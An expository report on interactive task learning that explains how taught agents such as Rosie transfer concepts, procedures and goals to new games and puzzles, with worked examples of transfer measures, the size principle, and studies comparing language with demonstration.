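# How interactively taught agents carry concepts and goals to new problems

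## What interactive teaching is and how transfer is measured

In interactive task learning, an artificial agent already in use learns a new task from a teacher through natural exchanges such as dialogue, demonstration and correction. The agent might be a household robot, a phone assistant or a game-playing program. The teacher is usually a person but can be another agent. In most machine learning, engineers fix the task in advance and train a system on thousands or millions of examples. An interactive teacher gives only a handful of examples, chosen to make a point, and the agent can ask for missing information.

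Interactive teaching is appealing partly because few people can program. In *Conversational Learning*, Arabshahi, Mazaitis and colleagues say that under 1% of people can program new abilities into their own phones or computers, and argue that teaching by conversation could let nearly everyone else add them too. But a lesson saves little effort if it works only on the problem it was taught on, so transfer matters. Transfer is the effect of earlier lessons on a later, different problem, measured by comparison with an agent that did not have those lessons.

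Researchers disagree somewhat about what counts as interactive task learning. Laird, Mohan and colleagues, in *Characteristics of the Learning Problem in Situated Interactive Task Learning*, adopt a broad definition from Tom Mitchell and colleagues, under which an agent gets better at a task through sensing, acting and, crucially, communicating with other agents. Wray, Taatgen and colleagues, in *Functional Knowledge Requirements for Interactive Task Learning*, require a two-way exchange, which excludes a single order, an instructional video, and a program that masters Atari games by playing them alone. Some of them would also require that the teacher intend to speed up the learning. Under the stricter definition, learning from a fixed batch of demonstrations or a file of written instructions falls outside the field, although it raises the same question of transfer.

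### Two board games

In *Learning Hierarchical Symbolic Representations to Support Interactive Task Learning and Knowledge Transfer*, Kirk and Laird (2019) explain what they want from Rosie, an agent that learns games through conversation. In their example, a person teaches an agent Tic-Tac-Toe, and the agent then encounters Three Men's Morris, in which each player places three pieces on a small board and then moves them, again trying to line up three. They break Tic-Tac-Toe into an initial state (an empty three-by-three grid), a goal (three of one's own marks in a row), a legal action (marking a blank square), a failure condition (the opponent getting three in a row) and the terms used in these descriptions, such as "occupied".

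The breakdown lets us identify what should carry over. "Three in a row" should work in Three Men's Morris with no further teaching. The rule for placing a mark covers only the opening. After that, players move their pieces, and someone has to teach the agent that part.

### What a teacher supplies

A lesson is any one thing the teacher supplies, and lessons differ in how much they spell out. A definition gives the meaning of a term. In Kirk and Laird (2016), *Learning General and Efficient Representations of Novel Games Through Interactive Instruction*, the teacher defines "free" for the agent by saying, "If a block is not on a location then it is free." An instruction tells the agent what to do. In an example from Arabshahi and colleagues, a phone user wants the alarm set half an hour earlier whenever it snows at night. When the phone cannot do this, the user breaks the task into steps: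 open the weather app, look at the current conditions, open the alarm app, and subtract 30 minutes.

A teacher can demonstrate a behaviour or its result. To demonstrate a behaviour, the teacher can steer a robot by remote control, move its joints by hand, or do the job in front of it. To demonstrate a result, the teacher can set up a finished state, such as a completed stack of disks in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. Laird and colleagues point out that the hand movements that produced the stack do not matter in this case.

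Corrections and evaluative feedback come after the agent has acted. A correction gives the right answer, while evaluative feedback only marks the attempt as good or bad. *Learning Task Knowledge* (Salvucci, Laird and colleagues) describes a robot that sorts objects into two boxes while the teacher says "yes" or "no, the other box". With two boxes the difference hardly matters, because "no" alone implies the other box, but on an empty Tic-Tac-Toe board it rules out only one of the nine squares.

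### Concepts, procedures and goals

An agent can carry concepts, procedures and goals from a lesson to a new problem. A concept is a condition that the agent can test in new situations, such as "clear" or "three in a row". A procedure is a sequence of steps, or a rule for choosing them. A goal is the condition or reward that the agent's behaviour aims at. A concept can also become a goal, as "three in a row" does once the teacher says that reaching it wins.

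Laird and colleagues use a key lime cake to explain the difference between goals and procedures. People can follow a recipe for one, but few could work out how to bake it from first principles, because they lack a usable description of the finished cake and do not know what most of the steps do chemically. However, a recipe can fail when the task changes slightly, and an agent that knows only the steps has trouble recovering from an interruption, because it does not know why it is performing each one or whether something else would work. An agent that has the goal and the legal actions can search for a solution from any starting position, provided the search is small enough to finish.

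The same contrast appears in Tic-Tac-Toe. An agent taught to "take the centre, then a corner" can't follow that procedure once the opponent has taken the centre, but an agent that knows what a win looks like can look for another move. The difference is greater in Three Men's Morris, because a list of placements doesn't specify which piece to slide.

### Near and far, help and harm

Kirk and Laird distinguish transfer within a task from transfer across tasks. In transfer within a task, the pieces, board or wording change but the game stays the same. For example, a child who learned Tic-Tac-Toe with pencil marks should be able to play it with coloured stones without hearing the rules again. Transfer across tasks means using a concept from one game in another, such as carrying "three in a row" from Tic-Tac-Toe into Three Men's Morris.

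Transfer is often nontrivial even within a task. Kirk (2019), in *Learning Hierarchical Compositional Task Definitions through Online Situated Interactive Language Instruction*, gives the example of the word "empty". On paper, an empty square is one without an X or an O, and on a board it is one without a stone. A person does not notice the switch, but an agent that stored "empty" as a test for ink marks would take every square on the board to be empty, even those with stones.

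Transfer can also be negative, meaning that the taught agent does worse on the new problem than an agent that had no lessons. Say the agent learned in Tic-Tac-Toe that it has "captured" a square when a red block sits there, and in the next game the red blocks belong to the opponent. An untaught agent would have to ask what "captured" means, but if the taught agent applies its old definition without checking, it will mistake the opponent's winning line for its own. The teacher then has to find and undo the old lesson before the agent can learn the new one.

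Learning a new task can also damage performance on an old one. Salvucci and colleagues call this "interference", whereas Kirk and Laird use the same word for old knowledge getting in the way of a new task. This report counts only the second as negative transfer. Salvucci and colleagues expect an agent that generalises readily to gain more from similar tasks but also to confuse more of the dissimilar ones.

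### The measures

Most measures of transfer start from a score on held-out problems, which are test problems the teacher did not use. For Three Men's Morris, these could be board positions that never came up in the lessons. Researchers must also decide what counts as success. In Kirk and Laird's 2016 experiments, the agent passes on a game if it picks legal moves and detects when it has won or lost, so it could pass and still play badly. Rules and skill can at least be separated in board games, but Salvucci and colleagues note that in many other tasks it is harder to distinguish a legal action from a merely good one.

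The standard measures of transfer come from reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error from a reward signal. In *Transfer Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains*, Taylor and Stone (2009) derive several measures by comparing two learning curves on the new task, one for an agent with earlier training and one for an agent without it.

The initial advantage, or "jumpstart", is the gap between the curves before either agent has practised the new task. It doesn't measure how fast they learn from there. Time to threshold is the amount of practice an agent needs to reach a set level, so it depends on which level the experimenter chooses. Final performance is the level at which a curve flattens out. It can be hard to tell when a curve has flattened, and two agents may end up equally good after very different amounts of practice.

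The last two measures use the area under the curve, which is the total reward that an agent collects during learning. The transfer ratio compares the areas *A*:

*r* = (*A* with transfer − *A* without transfer) / *A* without transfer

If the area under the learning curve is 1,000 with transfer and 500 without, the transfer ratio (the difference divided by the area without transfer) is 1. Multiplying every reward by ten leaves the ratio unchanged, but adding a fixed bonus to every game changes it. A bonus that adds 500 to both areas lowers the ratio to 0.5, even though both agents play exactly as before. The ratio also depends on the length of the test, because a slow learner that finishes slightly higher will eventually overtake a fast one in total reward. Taylor and Stone recommend using several measures together, and warn that none of theirs supports comparisons between different domains.

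For interactive teaching the scarce resource is usually the teacher's time. Salvucci and colleagues therefore suggest counting the instructions, demonstrations or trials that an agent needs before it reaches a given level on a new task, and Kirk and Laird count words. Either count gives a saving:

saving = 1 − (teaching needed after earlier lessons / teaching needed from scratch)

The following invented figures show how the measures can give different results. Two copies of an agent learn Three Men's Morris, one after lessons in Tic-Tac-Toe.

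| On Three Men's Morris | After Tic-Tac-Toe | From scratch | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out positions correct before any lesson on the new game | 40% | 10% | initial advantage of 30 points |
| Words of teaching until 90% are correct | 60 | 150 | saving of 0.6 |
| Held-out positions correct at the end | 95% | 95% | none |

The saving is 1 − 60/150 = 0.6, so the earlier lessons cut the teacher's work by 60%. An experimenter who looked only at the last row would conclude that nothing had transferred. If the agent with Tic-Tac-Toe lessons had needed 180 words because it was confused about red blocks, the saving would be 1 − 180/150 = −0.2, which is negative transfer. The saving is time to threshold measured in teaching instead of practice, and it has the same weakness, since a threshold of 60% instead of 90% could give a quite different result.

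Whether to count the earlier lessons is a separate decision. If the agent needed 120 words to learn Tic-Tac-Toe and 60 more to learn Three Men's Morris, the total is 180, compared with 150 for learning Three Men's Morris directly. Taylor and Stone think the total is the more suitable measure when a person designs a sequence of tasks to lead up to a hard one, yet most of the methods they surveyed assumed such a person and did not count the earlier training. For a taught agent, the choice seems to depend on why the earlier lessons were given. If the owner wanted the agent to play Tic-Tac-Toe anyway, only the 60 later words count. If Tic-Tac-Toe was only preparation for Three Men's Morris, teaching it first added 30 words.

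The word count also depends on the teacher. In Kirk and Laird's large teaching runs, scripts replaced the human teacher and skipped every concept the agent had already learned. Real teachers forget what the agent knows and explain concepts such as "clear" again, so the reduction in words is probably smaller in practice.

### The untaught control

All of these measures need an untaught control, which is the same agent with the same tools, test problems and number of attempts, but without the lessons. A taught agent's score alone doesn't show how much the lessons helped. Suppose a taught agent handles 90% of held-out positions correctly. If the control handles 20%, the lessons added 70 percentage points. If it handles 88%, they added two, and if it handles 95%, they lowered the score by five.

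Salvucci and colleagues observe that learning almost never happens from scratch. Even Rosie, which begins with no knowledge of any particular game, has built-in tests for colours, counts and spatial relations. When its teacher explains that locations are "in a line" if they are "linear", the lesson attaches a new phrase to geometry Rosie already has. A control agent has the same built-in geometry, so comparing it with the taught agent measures only what the lesson added.

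The problem is much bigger with a language model. Its training text very likely contains the rules of Tic-Tac-Toe and much advice on playing it, and may well contain the same for Three Men's Morris. If the model plays correctly after a lesson, that doesn't show that the lesson worked. The remedy is to give the same model the same problems without the lesson. A written skill, a stored package of instructions that a language model agent loads for a relevant task, needs the same check, because the agent might have managed without it.

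For that control to be fair, the taught and untaught models should see the same description of the answer format. If only the lesson explains how to write down a move, the untaught model may fail on notation alone, and the lesson gets credit for teaching the game. An experimenter can also change a rule, say by making three in a row lose, so that knowledge from training suggests the wrong moves. This makes prior knowledge less likely to be mistaken for the effect of the lesson, but the control is still needed because a capable model may work out the changed game from the test problem itself.

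Retesting the agent on the problem it was taught measures retention. A lookup table that pairs each taught position with the taught move would score 100% on this test but fail on new positions. Retention tests are still worth running alongside transfer tests because they help explain failures. An agent that fails on a new problem may have lost the lesson, or it may have retained the lesson but been unable to extend it.

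Arabshahi and colleagues give a small example of the difference between remembering a procedure and transferring it. A user teaches an agent on their phone to carry out a request to tell the project team about a meeting at four. Repeating that request would show only that the agent had remembered the procedure. The user instead asks it to tell an assistant that the user will be busy at four. The recipient and the message are both different, so the agent can't just resend the old message. This is fairly near transfer within a task. The example doesn't show whether the lesson would help with another kind of request, such as moving the meeting.

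## What a lesson leaves open, and how rules, corrections and demonstrations settle it

A lesson can transfer only if the agent learns what the teacher meant, and a few examples rarely settle that. Suppose a table holds 40 objects. Ten are red, 12 are cubes, and 4 are both. A teacher drops three red cubes into a bin and tells a robot to carry on. The teacher may want the bin to hold the red cubes, all the red objects, all the cubes, or everything on the table, which would leave the robot 1, 7, 9, or 37 objects to move, respectively.

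A robot that interprets a lesson too broadly overgeneralises. It applies the lesson where it does not hold and clears away things the teacher wanted to keep. If it interprets the lesson too narrowly, it undergeneralises and stops after one more cube when the teacher wanted an empty table.

A fourth red cube would not help, because it also fits all four concepts. If any collection of the 40 objects on the table counts as a possible concept, the number of concepts grows from four to 2⁴⁰, about 1.1 trillion. The three examples rule out only the collections that omit any of the three cubes. About 137 billion remain, and any other object on the table belongs to exactly half of those. So an agent that only discards concepts that don't fit learns nothing about whether the next object belongs. It needs some reason to prefer one fitting concept to another. Imitation learners face the same problem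 when an irrelevant cue accompanies every demonstrated action, and agents that infer goals face it when one behaviour would serve several goals.

### The size principle

One such reason comes from asking how the examples came about. Suppose the teacher draws each example at random from the concept itself. A concept *h* with |*h*| members then yields any particular member with probability 1/|*h*|, so the probability of *n* examples is

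P(examples | *h*) = (1/|*h*|)ⁿ if every example belongs to *h*, and 0 otherwise.

Bayes' rule multiplies this likelihood by the concept's prior probability (how plausible it was before the lesson) and rescales the results to add up to 1. A smaller concept spreads its probability over fewer objects, so an example that fits both a smaller and a larger concept favors the smaller one, and each further example multiplies the advantage. Tenenbaum and Griffiths call this the size principle in *Generalization, similarity, and Bayesian inference* (2001). They meant it to apply both to a robin learning which worms are good to eat and to a doctor judging which hormone levels are healthy.

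For three red cubes, the likelihoods are 1/64 for "red cubes", 1/1,000 for "red things", 1/1,728 for "cubes" and 1/64,000 for "anything". With equal priors, "red cubes" has a probability of about 0.91. If the teacher had meant red things, it would be quite a coincidence for all three to be cubes.

| Concept | Members | After one red cube | After three red cubes | After three red cubes and a red ball |
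|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cubes | 4 | 0.55 | 0.91 | 0 |
| Red things | 10 | 0.22 | 0.06 | 0.996 |
| Cubes | 12 | 0.18 | 0.03 | 0 |
| Anything | 40 | 0.05 | 0.001 | 0.004 |

The red ball in the last column eliminates "red cubes" and "cubes". "Red things" and "anything" are both consistent with the examples, but the size principle favours "red things" by (40/10)⁴, or 256 to 1.

The table assumes that the teacher puts each object back before drawing the next. This matters little, since "red cubes" rises to about 0.95 after three examples if the objects stay in the bin. The other assumptions matter more. Three red cubes favour "red cubes" over "red things" by (10/4)³, or about 16 to 1, so a robot that initially considered "red things" 16 times as likely would end up undecided between the two. How the teacher picks the objects also matters. If the teacher had grabbed three objects blindly from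 everything on the table and then announced that all three belonged in the bin, every concept that contains them would fit the announcement equally well, and the probabilities would stay at 0.25 each. If the teacher drops the red ball in by accident, "red cubes" is ruled out for good unless the robot allows for mistakes.

### Examples from a helpful teacher

The computer scientists Sally Goldman and Michael Kearns asked how few labelled examples a teacher needs when choosing them deliberately rather than drawing them at random. Their measure, the teaching dimension of a set of concepts, is the number of examples needed to teach the hardest concept in the set when the teacher chooses them as well as possible and the learner only rules out every concept that doesn't fit them.

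For the four concepts on the table, the teaching dimension is 2. To teach "red cubes", the teacher holds up a red ball and a blue cube and says that neither belongs in the bin. To teach "red things", the teacher puts the red ball in and leaves the blue cube out. To teach "anything", the teacher only needs to put a blue ball in. None of these minimal lessons includes a red cube, because red cubes belong in the bin under all four concepts. The robot can also identify the concept by asking about one red ball and one blue cube, since each of the four possible pairs of answers matches a different concept. The teaching dimension is this small because there are only four possible concepts. If any collection of objects could be the concept, the teaching dimension would be 40, and the teacher would have to label every object on the table.

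Goldman and Kearns' learner ignores why the teacher chose those examples. A learner that considers this can draw stronger conclusions. Suppose the robot assumes its teacher picks objects in proportion to the probability that a simple learner that only eliminates concepts would then give the right one. A red cube leaves that simple learner with four concepts at 1/4 each, while a red ball leaves it with two at 1/2 each. A teacher who meant "red things" would therefore be twice as likely to pick any particular red ball as any particular red cube, and would pick each red cube with probability 1/16 instead of 1/10. The probability of picking a particular red cube also falls from 1/12 to 1/20 for "cubes" and from 1/40 to 1/120 for "anything", but stays at 1/4 for "red cubes". After three red cubes, the robot now gives "red cubes" a probability of 0.98 instead of 0.91, because it expects that a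 helpful teacher who wanted all the red things would have included a ball.

People do teach like this to some extent. In two experiments in *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016), people changed their behaviour to signal a goal when they were showing a task instead of just doing it. Standard algorithms for inferring goals learned better from these demonstrations, even though the algorithms don't account for teaching.

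The risk is that the person isn't teaching. Someone clearing the nearest corner of the table may happen to bin three red cubes, and a robot that assumes the person chose those cubes to teach it something will assign 98% probability to a conclusion the person never meant to convey.

Kondylidis, Rafanelli and colleagues (2025), in *Stop replacing salt with sugar!*, tested how the choice of examples affects performance on unseen cases. Their agent learns ingredient substitutions in recipes from one example at a time. They simulated the teacher with about 49,000 substitutions from the comments on a recipe website, and scored the agent on about 10,700 others. A "tutoring policy" picked each example, and was designed to favor representative ones that overlapped little. After 100 examples, the agent performed half as well as after the full training set, which is about 500 times larger.

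The agent also used FoodOn, a public database that sorts foods into nested categories. If an agent treats all ingredients as unrelated, it can't apply an example about one kind of bean to another kind. With FoodOn's categories, the two beans share part of their description, and the weight of a shared category halves with each step up the hierarchy. The categories give the agent another way to choose among concepts that fit the examples. The experiment doesn't show that 100 examples can capture one cook's taste, though, because the substitutions came from many people. The tutoring policy was also designed as advice for human teachers, not as a model of what they do, and a person in a kitchen can hardly search 49,000 examples for the best next one.

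### Stated rules and stored corrections

A correction leaves the same kind of gap as any other example. *Learning to Assemble Novel Structures with Unfamiliar Parts under Semantic Constraints* (Park, Lascarides and Ramamoorthy, 2026) illustrates this with a robot building a toy dump truck. The robot picks a part that fits physically, but the teacher stops it. The reason might be that no coloured part of a dump truck may be yellow, or that a dump truck must have a red chassis centre. The robot can't tell from the correction alone which rule applies, or whether it covers only dump trucks or trucks in general.

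Park and colleagues compared agents that could use different kinds of feedback. The agents worked in a simulated world with 22 types of part and six types of truck, and started without knowing any of the part names, truck types or rules. A visual classifier learned to recognise parts from labelled examples, while a logic-based planner chose which parts to join and in what order. In each of 30 runs, an agent built 40 trucks. The first five were generic trucks, with only the right parts on the table. After that, the experimenters kept introducing new truck types and parts, including "distractors", parts that fit the truck physically but break one of its rules.

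Four versions of the agent shared the same planner and vision system:

| Agent | Learns part names? | What it stores when it breaks a rule |
|---|---|---|
| Cases without names | No | The single correction, in its own internal symbols |
| Names only | Yes | Nothing |
| Names and cases | Yes | The single correction ("use this instead of this") |
| Names and rules | Yes | The general rule that the teacher states |

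A rule covers many more situations than a stored case. Suppose an agent puts a yellow fender on a dump truck, and the teacher points to a red one. An agent that stores cases records roughly that, when building a dump truck, it shouldn't use a yellow fender of this type if a red one of that type is available. This case doesn't help when the next truck needs a cabin, or when the alternative fender is green. Thirteen of the part types come in five colours, so covering the rule against yellow with swaps between parts of the same type could take up to 52 cases (13 types times 4 permitted colours). An agent that learns rules needs only one sentence from the teacher, which it translates into logic that the planner applies to the next choice of parts.

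Park and colleagues counted five kinds of error equally: joining parts that don't go together, joining them at the wrong angle or position, using a distractor, failing to find a needed part, and running out of planning time. The agent with part names and rules consistently accumulated fewer errors than the others. The agent that stored single corrections did not reliably do better than the one with part names alone, and the confidence intervals of their error curves overlapped. The agent without names did much worse than the other three.

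The three agents that learned part names recognised parts about equally well, as measured by F1 scores, which penalise both missed and false identifications. Better recognition therefore does not explain the advantage of rules. The types of error support this conclusion, since the agent with rules used fewer distractors as the lessons went on. The agent taught only names was not told the rules, so it serves as the control for them. There was no separate test set, but each truck was a newly sampled problem, and the agent had to act before the teacher corrected it. Errors on later trucks are therefore a fair measure of transfer within the domain.

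It is less clear how much this counts against corrections, because the case memory kept every detail of each correction and had no way to extract what several had in common. Park and colleagues chose this design deliberately and suggest learning general rules from cases as future work. An agent that applied something like the size principle to a dozen corrections could probably recover some of the rules. The experiment is therefore evidence against storing corrections verbatim, but it does not show how well an agent could generalise from them.

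The experimental conditions also made it easier for the rules to work. The simulator supplied each object's exact outline and position, and a perfect controller carried out the movements. The dialogue followed a fixed protocol in which the teacher stated a true rule as soon as the agent broke it. An owner at home might not notice the broken rule, or might not be able to put it into words. Park and colleagues did not test transfer to another domain.

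### Telling and showing

Stating a rule is one form of telling, and experiments with people compare telling and showing more directly. In *Show or tell?*, Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2023) paired people up in an online game. The learner had eight seconds to steer a character around a screen and collect objects, some worth one point and others worth minus one. Only the teacher could see the values. After each round, the teacher either sent chat messages or replayed the level while the learner watched. After ten rounds, the learner had to give the value of each of the eight possible combinations of colour, shape and fill.

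The first experiment had 208 pairs and three levels of difficulty. At the easiest level, a single feature determined the value (for example, everything blue was good). A harder concept was "filled pink shapes and hollow blue shapes". Language worked better than demonstration overall, and its lead grew with difficulty. The regression coefficients imply that the odds of a correct answer with language were about 1.2 times those with demonstration for the easiest concepts, 2.3 times for the intermediate ones and 3.6 times for the hardest.

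Like the robot with the red cubes, a learner who watches a teacher collect a pink circle can't tell whether the color, the shape or both matter. Learners who saw demonstrations tended to settle on a simpler concept than the true one, though the statistical evidence for this was weak (p = 0.045). For example, someone who sees the teacher pick up mostly triangles may conclude only that triangles are good.

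The second experiment, with 284 pairs, hid the colours, shapes and fills from some of the teachers, who could still see where the good and bad objects were. Of these teachers, those using chat could only point to particular objects, with messages like "top left the top 2 are negative", and their learners did far worse. Those using demonstrations taught the same way as before, and their learners did only slightly worse.

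An earlier version of the game includes an untaught control. Sumers, Ho and Griffiths (2020), in *Show or Tell?*, analysed 164 pairs and 111 people who played alone. The average scores were:

| | Teacher sees colours and shapes | Teacher sees only the values |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 100 | 59 |
| Demonstration | 98 | 105 |

People who played without a teacher, seeing only colours and shapes, also averaged 59, so chat from a teacher who could not see the relevant features did not raise the average score. People who could see the values averaged 168, so even the best teaching left a good deal unlearned.

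This matters for robots, because a person and a robot often don't perceive the same features. Kirk's example of "empty" (a square without ink, or a square without a stone) is a mild case. In the game, the teacher lacked features that the learner had. But a teacher who says "the flimsy ones" to a robot with no test for flimsiness will probably do no better than the chat teachers who scored 59. The robot first needs grounding, the link between a word and what the robot perceives.

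Language also lets a teacher leave things out. In the 2020 game, many teachers who used chat named the most valuable objects straight away but mentioned only late, or never, that triangles were worthless. Learners who watched demonstrations got a more complete but less exact idea of what was worth collecting. A teacher who collects everything worth having shows all of it, including anything they would not have thought to mention.

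Teachers in these games also did not choose their demonstrations very cleverly. In the second experiment of 2023, 75% of the demonstrations earned the highest possible score. In 2020, Sumers and colleagues told both players that the teacher's points would not count, which left teachers free to pick up a single object just to reveal its value, but they found no clear sign that teachers did so. This seems at odds with what Ho and colleagues found. The eight-second limit may have left little time for signalling, or a good score may have been informative enough. Either way, an agent that treats every demonstration as a carefully chosen message would often be wrong about teachers like these.

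Players' difficulty ratings suggest a reason to keep demonstrations even where language is more precise. For the intermediate concepts, demonstration teachers found the game easy and their learners found it hard, whereas chat teachers and their learners agreed on how hard it was. Since the teacher's time is the scarce resource, a method that is easy for the teacher may be worth some loss of precision if the agent can do the extra inference.

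All these learners were people who already knew words like "pink" and "triangle". *Characterizing tradeoffs between teaching via language and demonstrations in multi-agent systems* (2023) removes that advantage by using artificial neural agents that start with no shared conventions and have to develop their own signals. Language again worked better than demonstrations when teachers had low competence, and the agents taught by demonstration failed to learn when data were limited.

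### Instructions and descriptions

A teacher can give an instruction, which names an action ("take the spotted green mushroom"), or a description, which gives information about what is valuable ("green is worth 2"). The difference resembles the one between procedures and goals. In *How to talk so AI will learn*, Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022) use an imaginary mushroom guide to work out when each is more useful.

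The guide advises a tourist who will pick one mushroom from each of *H* patches, where the guide can see only the first. The value of a piece of advice is

*U* = (1/*H*) × *U*(this patch) + (1 − 1/*H*) × *U*(an average future patch).

With one patch, only the first term counts. As *H* grows, the second term takes over.

There are nine mushrooms, one for each combination of three colours and three textures. Green adds 2 points, blue subtracts 2, spots add 1 and stripes subtract 1. Red and solid add nothing. The best instruction is to take the spotted green mushroom, worth 3 points. This instruction averages 0.75 points on a future patch, because a random patch of three contains that mushroom only a third of the time, and a tourist who takes the instruction literally picks at random otherwise. "Green is worth 2" averages about 1.3, because about three patches in four contain something green.

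People seem to understand this without training. In the study, the 99 participants kept after screening each acted as a guide advising 28 tourists. They preferred to give instructions to tourists who would visit only one patch, and descriptions to tourists who would go on to patches the guide couldn't see.

Sumers and colleagues then gave this advice to several simulated agents and measured how well each would do on future patches, where a perfectly informed agent would average 1.75 points. An agent that took the advice literally averaged 0.79. Another agent inferred what values would have led the guide to give this advice, while also inferring from the type of advice how far ahead the guide was thinking. It averaged 0.94.

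Nearly all of the improvement came from instructions, where the inference added 0.42 points on average. On descriptions, it lowered the average slightly, by 0.07 points. If the guide says to take the spotted red mushroom and leave a striped red one, spots are probably better than stripes, and that holds in every patch. So an agent can learn a fair amount about the goal from an instruction if it considers why the teacher gave it.

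The inference depends on what the agent assumes about the guide. An agent that assumed every guide was thinking only of the current patch averaged 0.83, because it generalised too cautiously. One that assumed every guide was thinking four patches ahead averaged 0.91. An agent that inferred how far ahead the guide was thinking did slightly better even than one that knew how many patches the guide had been told about (0.93), because people didn't follow the theory exactly.

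The study also measured the benefit of advice to an agent that then learns by trial and error. Over 25 choices, an agent without advice scored 12.1 points below perfect play. The gap was 10.2 points with literal advice and 9.6 with the full inference, so most of the benefit came from having advice at all. Each choice was a single step, and the advice came from a fixed set of statements whose meanings both sides knew in advance. A task with many steps would be harder because the agent would also have to plan.

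### The limits of telling

The case for telling over showing is strongest for concepts made from features that the teacher and the agent can both perceive and name. Movement and position are harder to put into words. Specifying how two toy truck parts fit together takes six numbers, three for position and three for rotation, and few teachers could dictate them. In Park and colleagues' experiment, all four agents, including the one that learned rules, got this information from demonstrations. Once an agent had the necessary parts and joins, a sentence such as "a dump truck is a truck with a dumper" could define a new type of truck. The rules in this experiment therefore supplemented the demonstrations and could not have replaced them.

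Human teachers also rely heavily on demonstration, even in some fields with large specialised vocabularies. Sumers and colleagues list music, dance, cooking, sports, martial arts, medical procedures and vocational training as examples.

A spoken rule can also be ambiguous. "Missile trucks have a green fender" could mean that one fender is green or that they all are. Park and colleagues avoid the problem by fixing the translation in advance. Their agent takes this sentence to mean that at least one fender is green, and reads "all fenders of fire trucks are red" as a rule without exceptions. Everyday generalisations allow exceptions. People say that birds fly without thinking of penguins, but an agent that read the sentence as a rule without exceptions would expect penguins to fly.

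Rules are useful because they apply broadly, but for the same reason a mistaken rule can cause many errors. Suppose a teacher says that all truck fenders must be red, when this is true only of fire trucks. Park and colleagues' planner treats rules about "all" parts as absolute, so it would reject green and white fenders on every kind of truck. A mistaken swap stored as a single case would affect far fewer trucks. Their experiment could not measure the effect of mistaken rules, because the teacher's rules were always correct.

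Some evidence suggests that people try to state rules accurately. In the mushroom study, participants usually chose a true description even when an exaggerated one, such as "spotted is worth 2" when the true value was 1, would have earned the tourist more. But participants could check a table of the true values at any time, which someone teaching a household robot from memory can't do.

Sumers, Ho and Griffiths suggest using demonstrations first, to convey the general behaviour, and then specific corrections in words. Park and colleagues' rule-learning agent works in roughly this way. Their experiment did not vary the order or limit the teacher to a fixed amount of time to divide between the two, so it does not show how much a teacher should demonstrate before starting to explain.

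## Concepts defined in dialogue

A teacher's sentence can determine what a lesson means only if the agent can turn the words into something it can test. Rosie, the game-learning agent in Kirk and Laird's experiments, asks the teacher to define each word it has no definition for, until every definition rests on tests that Rosie's designers built in. Rosie can interpret a restricted form of English and has controlled a tabletop arm, a mobile robot and simulated boards. It runs on Soar, a general software framework for agents that combines if-then rules with several kinds of memory.

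### From a sentence to a test

To teach Rosie a goal, the teacher sets up a position in which the goal has been reached and then describes it. In a simple stacking puzzle, the teacher says that the small block sits on the medium one, with the large block underneath. Rosie's parser turns the description into a conjunction of predicates, which is a list of yes-or-no tests that must all hold at once:

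small(*x*₁) ∧ medium(*x*₂) ∧ large(*x*₃) ∧ on(*x*₁, *x*₂) ∧ below(*x*₃, *x*₂)

The *x*'s are placeholders, so the test works for any three blocks of the right sizes. Rosie arranges the tests in a tree, with tests on single objects, such as "small", at the bottom and tests on relations between objects, such as "on", higher up. It runs a higher test only on objects that passed the lower ones, which saves a lot of checking.

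Rosie then runs the tree's tests on the current position, which the teacher set up as an example of the goal, so every test should pass. If one fails, Rosie lacks a word or has the wrong meaning for it. It generally starts with the lowest failing test in the tree and asks for a definition. Rosie processes the answer in the same way, so a new word in the definition can lead to another question. The teacher therefore doesn't have to remember which words Rosie already knows.

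### Three in a row

Kirk and Laird print the dialogue in which a teacher gives Rosie the goal of Tic-Tac-Toe. Rosie plays red and has blocks on squares 1, 4, 7 and 9. The teacher says, "The goal is that three of the captured locations are in a line." Rosie can already recognise locations and pick three things out of a set, but has no definition of "captured" or "in a line". It asks about "captured" first, because that test is lower in the tree, and the teacher replies, "If a location is below a red block then it is captured." When Rosie asks about "in a line", the teacher defines it using the built-in test "linear".

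| Test, from the bottom of the tree up | Where it comes from | What passes in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Built in | All nine squares |
| Captured | Taught | Squares 1, 4, 7 and 9 |
| Three of | Built in | Four sets: {1, 4, 7}, {1, 4, 9}, {1, 7, 9}, {4, 7, 9} |
| In a line | Taught, using "linear" | {1, 4, 7} |

The stored goal contains no square numbers, so it also covers a winning diagonal that the teacher never set up.

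Rosie can reuse each part of the tree in later games. The whole goal carries over to Three Men's Morris, where Rosie again plays red. If a new game required four in a row, the teacher would have to give a new goal sentence, but Rosie could still use "captured" and "in a line". If the red blocks belonged to the opponent, only "captured" would have to change.

A teacher can plan for that change of colour by defining the player's colour separately. In the version of Othello that Kirk and Laird used in 2016, "your block" means a red block, and a location is captured if it is below "your block". If the colours swap, the teacher redefines "your block", and the meaning of "captured" changes with it. In the first game, this definition picks out the same squares as "below a red block", so no test on that game could distinguish the two. How far a definition carries to new games depends partly on where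 the teacher puts game-specific details.

The Eight Puzzle, in which the player slides tiles into their proper places, works in a similar way. The goal sentence, that there are eight "matched" locations, is the same for numbered tiles and coloured blocks. A location is matched if its number equals the number on its tile or, in the coloured version, if its colour agrees with that of its block.

Definitions that build on one another also keep the teacher's sentences short. The rule for sliding a tile uses the words "clear" and "adjacent". Kirk and Laird point out that without these words the teacher would need one long sentence in which it would be hard to tell which location each clause refers to.

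### How much teaching Rosie saved

In two experiments, Kirk and Laird used scripts to teach Rosie a set of games and puzzles in many random orders. They counted the words needed to teach each game at each position in the order.

| | 2016 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Games and puzzles | 17 | 40 |
| Random teaching orders | 3,000 | 1,000 |
| Learned correctly | All | All |
| Largest fall in words | About threefold | More than threefold, for Killer Sudoku |
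| Smallest gains | Frogs and Toads, Blocks World, Mahjong solitaire, a maze, Tower of Hanoi | Frogs and Toads, Blocks World |

The baseline is the number of words needed to teach a game when it is taught first. A threefold fall from that baseline saves about two-thirds of the words. Killer Sudoku is a Sudoku variant in which marked groups of squares must add up to given totals. It takes many words to teach from scratch because it has many constraints, but it shares most of its concepts with Sudoku and with KenKen, another number puzzle. The Five-Puzzle and the Eight-Puzzle share so much that 31 words were enough when one of them was taught last. Frogs and Toads, in which two groups of pieces swap sides, shares only the word "clear" with the other games.

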